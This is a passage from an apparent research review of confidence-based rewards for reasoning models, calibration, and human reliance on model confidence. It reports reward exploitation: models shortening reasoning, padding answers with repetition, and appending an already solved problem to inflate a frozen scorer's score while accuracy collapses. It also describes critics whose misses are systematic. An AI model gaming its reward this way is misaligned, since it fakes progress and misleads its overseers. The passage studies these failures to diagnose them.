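He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five rewards, tuning the settings for each. Two of the rewards are forms of entropy minimisation, which rewards the model for being less uncertain about its next token. One uses the entropy of the next-token distribution. The other uses the log-probability of the sampled token, which on average equals the negative of the entropy at that point in the text.

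| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole chain | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetition |
| Low average token entropy | Repetition |

Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole solution. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token solution has a probability of 0.36 and a 40-token solution 0.13. The model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out reasoning. He et al. expect that correcting for length would reduce this bias toward short solutions.

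Averaging entropy over tokens corrects for length, but the model can then lower the average by adding predictable text. If a 300-token solution averages 0.6 nats per token and the model adds 600 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats each, the average drops to 0.21 nats, even though the model is no more certain of its original reasoning.

Majority voting declines more slowly because it rewards only the final answer, so predictable wording earns no extra reward. He and colleagues suggest that self-certainty is also gentler because it compares each distribution with a uniform one instead of directly maximising probability. It may also be gentler because the model can raise its self-certainty by lowering the probability of implausible tokens, which hardly changes what it writes.

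Majority voting slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The model at first matched or beat one trained on correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while agreement among its chains kept rising. He et al. varied four settings, including the sampling temperature and the number of chains per question, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

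Zhao and colleagues reported that Intuitor resists this kind of exploitation if the model being trained computes the self-certainty scores. When a frozen copy of the original model scored the chains instead, the model being trained learned, near the 100th update, to append an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this, but later experiments show that it doesn't prevent collapse in longer training.

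### Shorter programs and surer mistakes

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four confidence rewards on programming in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long reasoning chains, and compared the results with those from GRPO rewarded by real test cases.

| | Confidence rewards, step 10 | Confidence rewards, step 100 | GRPO, step 100 |
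|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |

Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose at first when confidence was the reward. With the token-entropy reward, it peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, above the 15.4% that GRPO reached at step 100. But accuracy with the self-certainty reward had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Under the confidence rewards, the model also used words associated with reasoning less than half as often and repeated itself more.

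All four rewards are averages, so they don't penalise length directly. They probably favour shorter reasoning because exploratory reasoning is less predictable than finished code. Suppose a response has 1,000 reasoning tokens with an entropy of 1.2 nats each and 200 code tokens at 0.2 nats each, for an average of 1.03 nats. If the model cuts the reasoning to 200 tokens, the average falls to 0.70 nats, even though the model is no more confident in any particular token.

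The appendix, however, reports that under the same default settings, training with three of the four rewards ended after 150 to 170 steps with responses of about 8,000 tokens and almost no entropy. Either the responses shrank and later filled up with repetition, or the figures come from different runs. Jin and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Both shorter and longer responses fit a reward that the model can raise by dropping uncertain text or adding predictable text.

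The most relevant result for calibration is that, after 105 training steps, the confidence rewards had raised certainty in both right and wrong programs, and certainty overlapped more between the two groups than it did after GRPO. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH500, where Intuitor's self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than GRPO's did. The subjects and models differ, but timing is a plausible explanation, because Jin and colleagues measured certainty after the chains had collapsed. Rewarding confidence might improve this separation early in training and weaken it later.

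### Confident errors under RLVR

Checking the final answer doesn't fully prevent misplaced confidence. In *Momentum for Reasoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked token entropy during ordinary GRPO training on mathematics. They focused on "critical" tokens, which are among the 10% most uncertain in their chain and have changed noticeably in probability since training began. Average entropy at these tokens started at about 1.6 in both right and wrong chains, then fell faster and ended lower in the wrong ones. The researchers call this "hallucinated certainty".

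This is worrying, but it doesn't show that the model became most confident in its false steps. A wrong chain can contain many correct steps, and the labels cover only final answers. The set of critical tokens also changes during training, and as the model learns to solve easier problems, more of the wrong chains come from the hardest ones. Repetition in wrong chains could also lower their entropy.

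Their remedy, ISPO, adds a reward at the critical tokens. In a chain with the right answer, it rewards high probability. In a chain with the wrong answer, a critical token with entropy $H$ earns

$$H - \max(0,\ 0.3 - H)$$

An entropy of 0.69 gives a reward of 0.69, while an entropy of 0.13 gives −0.04, because the second term adds a penalty only when entropy is below 0.3. Removing this penalty lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 55.4% to 51.7%. ISPO also prevented the drop in entropy that occurred under GRPO at critical tokens in wrong reasoning chains.

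That last result is not surprising, since ISPO rewards the quantity that it measures. The method may also miss the worst mistakes. The confident wrong "4" from the earlier example has an entropy of 0.13 nats, so it would rarely be among the most uncertain 10% of tokens, where the surcharge applies. In a chain like D, the extra reward can make the model less certain in the correct steps as well as the false one.

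### Do several rewards prevent collapse?

Combining the voting and self-certainty rewards might prevent the failure each has alone, because voting ignores the reasoning and self-certainty ignores whether answers agree. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two is better than one* by weighting the two rewards equally. They first put both on the same scale, because otherwise self-certainty dominated the updates.

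With self-certainty as the only reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses shrank from about 990 tokens to 100, and its entropy fell from 2.4 nats to 0.08 by step 60. With voting as the only reward, the model's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. Its responses grew longer and less certain, but their final answers converged. Combining the two rewards kept GSM8K accuracy between 65% and 73% until step 200, but accuracy then fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

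It makes sense that combining the confidence and agreement rewards delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. One reward can correct the other only when they score a reply differently, and a model that gives the same short reply to every question gets the maximum reward for both.

Joarder and colleagues therefore added a penalty called KL-Cov. In each batch, it selects the 2% of tokens whose log-probabilities and advantages vary together most strongly, and discourages large changes to their probabilities. These tokens contribute most to the loss of entropy. With the penalty, the combined method kept between 89% and 100% of its best GSM8K accuracy across four models. Intuitor kept 81% of its best accuracy in one model and none in the other three.

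This is good evidence that the penalty prevents collapse over those runs, which lasted 200 to 340 steps. But Joarder and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and He and colleagues' most stable run failed only after about 1,000 steps. The results also don't show whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

Simpler safeguards helped less in the code study. A penalty for drifting from the original model slowed the collapse under self-certainty and preserved some entropy under two of the other rewards, but it didn't restore the lost accuracy. Jin and colleagues recommend a high sampling temperature, but their runs at 1.2 all ended with lower accuracy than those at 0.8.

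### Stopping early or training on little

If the gains come first and the damage later, a researcher could stop in time. Jin and colleagues trained a model with self-certainty, then switched to GRPO for 40 more steps. The model reached 15.1% when they switched at step 50, about the same as with GRPO from the start (15.4%), but only 12.0% when they switched at step 105. For two of the other rewards, the late switch lowered the score by less than half a point. So stopping early can prevent lasting damage and reduce the need for test cases, but it didn't make the final model better than GRPO alone.

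It is hard to know when to stop training, because the reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. A sudden drop in output length or entropy can warn of this without labels, though the warning may come late. He and colleagues propose a measure called the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which the reward's accuracy drops below 1%. Among seven models, those that reached this step later also gained more from ordinary RLVR. They say the measure needs no correct answers, but they define the reward's accuracy by comparing it with the reward that a correct answer would give. Waiting until accuracy drops below 1% to stop training would also be far too late to prevent the collapse.

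In He and colleagues' experiments, the model did not collapse within 600 updates when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did when trained on 512 or more. With 32 problems, it moved about half as far from its starting point as with 512. With so few problems, the model seems to memorise the answers without changing its general behaviour.

But a stable model may still be poorly calibrated. He and colleagues also picked 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. Training on this small dataset made the model give those wrong answers more consistently, but it protected accuracy elsewhere, and scores on two competitions improved. In the code study, training on 279 problems delayed the collapse to about step 70 but did not prevent it.

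### A signal from outside

According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the greater the risk of miscalibration and reward exploitation. A calculator marks "25% of 8 is 4" wrong however confident the model becomes, so the model can't improve its score by shortening or repeating its text.

He et al. instead rewarded the model based on its own checks of its expressions in the Countdown number puzzle. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one, and this reward worked far better than rewarding low entropy. The check's accuracy dipped around step 200 as the model learned to exploit it, then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the number of correct solutions kept rising.

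He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the model still does the judging. The reward's success depends on how well the model can check solutions. The base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions learned with both and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case, since checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic, whereas checking whether a legal argument follows from its premises may be nearly as hard as writing it.

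In the code study, real test cases kept length and entropy from collapsing, but they check only the finished program. Chen, Shen and colleagues also saw entropy in the wrong chains fall fastest under GRPO with correct answers.

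## What overconfident and underconfident steps cost

A program or a reader uses confidence to decide whether to accept a step, reject it or check it again. A score that is too high or too low does harm only if it changes that decision, and the amount of harm depends on the kind of mistake that results.

### When to accept a step

Let $W$ be the cost of accepting a wrong step and $R$ the cost of rejecting a right one. If the step is right with probability $p$, accepting it costs $(1-p)W$ on average and rejecting it costs $pR$. Accepting is cheaper when $(1-p)W < pR$, which is the same as

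$$p > \frac{W}{W+R}$$

With $W = 9$ and $R = 1$, the threshold is 0.9. Here are two steps with misleading scores.

| Reported confidence | How often such steps are right | Decision | Expected cost | Cost of the opposite decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80% | Accept | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.70 | 95% | Reject | 0.95 | 0.45 |

A score of 0.99 for steps that are right 92% of the time is also miscalibrated, but it does no harm here because accepting the step is the better choice at either probability. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold falls to 0.5, and both scores in the table lead to the right decision.

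$W$ varies from step to step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels whole partial chains instead of single steps, because an error carries into the steps after it. The false discount in the pens problem spoils one later step, but the same mistake at step three of a twenty-step chain can spoil seventeen. A false remark that no later step uses does almost no harm. A program should therefore require higher confidence for steps that much of the later reasoning depends on.

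Checking again is often better than either accepting or rejecting. Suppose a recheck costs $K$ and always settles whether the step is right. It is the cheapest option when

$$\frac{K}{R} < p < 1 - \frac{K}{W}$$

With $K = 0.3$, that covers every step with a score between 0.3 and about 0.97. Both steps in the table would get a recheck, for a loss of 0.3 each, so a reliable recheck with a small $K$ removes most of the harm from moderate miscalibration. It doesn't help with a wrong step that scores 0.99, because that score is above the range and the step isn't rechecked.

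Two studies have used a model's confidence to decide when to recheck its answers to factual questions. Xie and colleagues had a model look up documents only when its confidence was low. On trivia questions, it looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have gotten by doing so for all of them. Choosing 58% of the questions at random would have given about 58% of the gain.

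Guo and colleagues used their "uncertain" marker, together with a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, to decide when to look something up. This system triggered lookups for 128 of 848 wrong answers before training and 576 of 653 after. About 83% of its lookups after training were for wrong answers, so roughly 116 were unnecessary if this figure and the 576 come from the same questions. At the costs above, the unnecessary lookups would add up to 35 and the 77 missed wrong answers to 693. Given how high the cost of an error is, looking things up even more often would be worthwhile.

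### How readers respond to confidence

A person who reads a model's answer has to decide whether to rely on it, usually without a numerical confidence score. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual speakers hard geography questions and only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They relied on replies with strongly worded openings 65% of the time.

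In a separate test on exam questions, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 39% and 49% of those from two Llama models (all three models date from 2024). Rathi and colleagues multiply GPT-4o's error rate by the rate at which people accepted strongly worded answers, and estimate that people would accept a wrong answer nearly 10% of the time when GPT-4o sounds certain. The estimate assumes that people behave the same way on both kinds of question and can't recognize a wrong answer when they see one.

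Whether 65% is too much depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an unnecessary lookup. Relying on answers that are right 85% of the time makes sense if a wrong answer is less than about 5.6 times as bad. For the weaker Llama model, the limit is about 1. Both models may use the same phrase, and then the reader can't tell which limit applies. Leaving out expressions of certainty doesn't help, because people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones.

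Confident wording also affects how closely people read the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one reasoning chain about a moral scenario with a picture. Some chains were sound, and the researchers had planted an error in the others.

| Chain | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
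| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers reported an error in 50.4% of chains with hedged wording and 40.5% of chains with confident wording. These figures seem to include chains without errors, since readers reported an error in an average of 58% of chains across the three flawed kinds. Part of the drop may therefore be fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues found that tone had the strongest effect on chains with missing steps, where readers already overlooked most of the errors.

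Tone hardly changed how much readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the model. Readers who missed the error agreed with the verdict more than those who spotted it, with average ratings of 4.08 and 3.30 out of 7. The rating for sound chains was 4.21, close to that of readers who missed the error. Some readers who missed it may have looked less carefully because they already agreed.

The model's certainty can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions, though perhaps only slightly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw no explanation rated their confidence at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI was very certain and 5.68 when it was not.

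*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether the reasoning itself persuades people. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were right.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
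|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The reasoning chain | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the table, showing a reasoning chain raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, compared with showing no explanation. This doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that reasoning chains raise acceptance whether the answer is right or wrong. The results for showing an argument for the answer fit that claim a little better. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, differences of four to seven points could easily be chance, including the apparent benefit of seeing both sides.

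The group that saw reasoning chains showed a clearer sign of persuasion, because a chain that seemed helpful was a poor guide to whether its answer was right. When these readers called a chain helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

### Can people correct for a miscalibrated model?

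If people learn that a model is right 80% of the time when it says "95%", they can correct for this themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right across 50 trials, with its stated confidence as the only useful clue. With an overconfident AI, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 87%. With an underconfident AI, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%.

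Li and Steyvers tested people under unusually favourable conditions. Participants learned after every trial whether the AI had been right, which rarely happens to someone reading a legal or medical argument. The AI's confidence also separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.99 (calculated from the distributions used in the study), compared with 0.86 for CASPO's step entropy. When confidence ranks right and wrong answers poorly, shifting the threshold can't fix the ranking, and neither can Platt scaling.

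Many participants also failed to learn a reversed signal, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In the last twenty trials, 44% of the participants given this signal were still below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Such reversals occur in real models, including the distilled model that Li and colleagues studied, where confidence became higher in wrong chains than in right ones late in the reasoning.

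### The cost of too much doubt

Rejecting correct work is a less visible mistake, because nobody sees the answer the model would have reached. Suppose a model declines to answer 200 questions because its confidence is 0.7, but it would have gotten 95% of them right. It avoids 10 wrong answers and loses 190 right ones. With $W = 9$ and $R = 1$, the total penalty is 190 for declining, compared with 90 for answering.

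In a program, the effect of wrongly rejecting a step depends on what happens next. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, and each rejection ends the chain, only 36% of sound twenty-step chains are completed. If the program has the model rewrite each rejected step instead, it needs about 5% more steps. That 5% estimate is too low when the checker keeps rejecting the same valid step however the model words it.

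Unfamiliar steps are especially likely to be scored too low, because they may contain improbable tokens or lead to work that the model can't finish. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 but got a low score from a scorer trained on sampled continuations. A model trained on such scores would learn to assign low confidence to a correct conversion.

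Acting on a bad confidence signal can be worse than ignoring it. For the model that Li and colleagues trained to imitate correct chains, a majority vote solved 59.8% of problems, while picking the most confident chain solved only 47.2%. Some of that loss comes from giving up the vote, so early stopping is a fairer comparison. With the distilled model, a program that could stop low-confidence chains at any point reached 23.5% accuracy on AIME 2025 using 30% of the full number of tokens. When the program could stop chains only in their first 60%, before the signal reversed, it reached 26.7% with the same token budget, apparently because it no longer discarded good chains late in their reasoning.

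People also reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing the prediction of an AI they knew had been right about 76% of the time. If that rate held for these questions, always following the AI would have added another 26 points. Participants switched to the AI's conflicting answer less often when they were more confident in their own. In Palod and colleagues' study, readers rejected 25% to 40% of the right answers, depending on what they saw.

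A stricter checker catches more errors but usually rejects sound reasoning more often. Park and colleagues tried three prompts for a model that looked for missing steps.

| Prompt | Missing steps found | Sound chains rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% |
| Asks specifically about missing steps | 90% | 50% |

The second prompt improves on the first with no tradeoff. The third finds another 11% of the flawed chains but rejects another 30% of the sound ones. If $W = 9$, $R = 1$, and missing steps are the only flaw, the third prompt is worth using over the second only when fewer than about 77% of the chains are sound.

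### Errors the critic cannot see

The problems described so far arise when the model's confidence doesn't match the labels. Systematic errors in the labels also cause problems, even if the model's confidence matches the labels perfectly.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and the critic accepts all 900 right steps but also 20 of the wrong ones. A model that learns to match the critic's verdicts perfectly will have high confidence in 920 steps and low confidence in the other 80. If each accepted wrong step carries a penalty of $W = 9$, accepting only the 920 steps reduces the total penalty from 900 to 180. Although the critic catches 80% of all the errors, it catches none of the 20 that remain, so running it again would not help.

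The model also gives these 920 steps a confidence of 1, although only about 97.8% of them are right. Accepting them is sensible as long as $W$ is below 45. In a medical or engineering calculation, a wrong step might do much more harm than that, and the program should then recheck the steps. But a confidence of 1 is above every possible threshold, so the program accepts them however large $W$ is.

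Training on the critic's verdicts may even remove a useful warning. Suppose the untrained model gave half of the 20 missed steps a confidence of 0.6. A program would have rechecked those ten. After training, the model gives them a confidence of 1, so the program doesn't recheck them.

This is the worst case. Random misses, like randomly flipped labels, would do less harm because the model would give all 100 wrong steps a confidence of 0.2, and a program could reject them all.

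But some evidence suggests that critics' misses are quite systematic. Park and colleagues ran a model five times on each of 50 chains with a missing step, and it detected the gap in 28.4% of the runs. If the runs had been independent, at least one of the five would have detected the gap in about 81% of the chains. The actual figure was 42%, so the model missed most of the gaps in all five runs, and rerunning it was of limited use.

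*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that step-scoring models often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. It attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones, even within many failed chains. In an example from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, a scorer gave a high score to the claim that 481 is prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. The number looks prime, and a language model that misses the factors when writing a step may miss them again when judging it.

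### Testing with labels from elsewhere

A test that uses the same critic can't detect any of this. The table shows how the model in the example would score on the critic's labels and on the true labels.

| Measure | Critic's labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confident steps that are right | 100% | 97.8% |
| Wrong steps with high confidence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 100 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.02 |
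| AUROC, all steps | 1 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, steps the critic accepted | Cannot be computed | 0.5 |

New questions don't help if the same critic labels them, so the labels have to come from a source that makes different mistakes.

The last row, which covers only the steps the critic accepted, is the most informative. The critic labels all of these steps correct, so AUROC can only be computed with true labels. An AUROC of 0.5 means the model has only learned to copy the critic. A value well above 0.5 would mean the model's confidence contains information about errors the critic missed, which is the best reason to train such a signal instead of just running the critic.

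Finding rare errors requires many labels. An auditor who draws steps at random from the 920 must read about 130 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 errors, and several times as many to estimate their frequency well. It makes sense to spend most of this effort on high-confidence steps, since nobody would otherwise recheck them. Given the effect of tone in Park and colleagues' study, auditors should probably not see the model's confidence before they judge a step.

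Human labels are not automatically independent either. Missing steps were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect, so a person checking a critic's verdicts may overlook the same gaps. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose long reasoning chains found them repetitive and hard to follow, and turned to web searches and other outside information. Calculators and proof-checking software are more independent, but they can check only claims that someone can put into a form they can process.

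Another way to get reliable labels is to plant errors in correct reasoning chains, as Park and colleagues did. The researchers then know where the error is without anyone having to find it. But planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes by itself, and a model may be less confident in them simply because it would not have written them.

The test should also include questions unlike those in training and measure ranking as well as calibration. Wang and colleagues found that their supervised warm-up improved calibration, but AUROC, a measure of ranking, fell from 65.7% to 61.2% on general questions, a kind not used in the warm-up. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a more serious failure, in which a step scorer trained on automatically generated labels got a very low F1 score against the human labels in ProcessBench.

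Independent labels can become less reliable for measuring a model once researchers have used them to select it. If researchers compare twenty training runs on the same audited steps and keep the best, they favour runs whose errors the auditors happened to miss. They need a separate set of labels for the final measurement.
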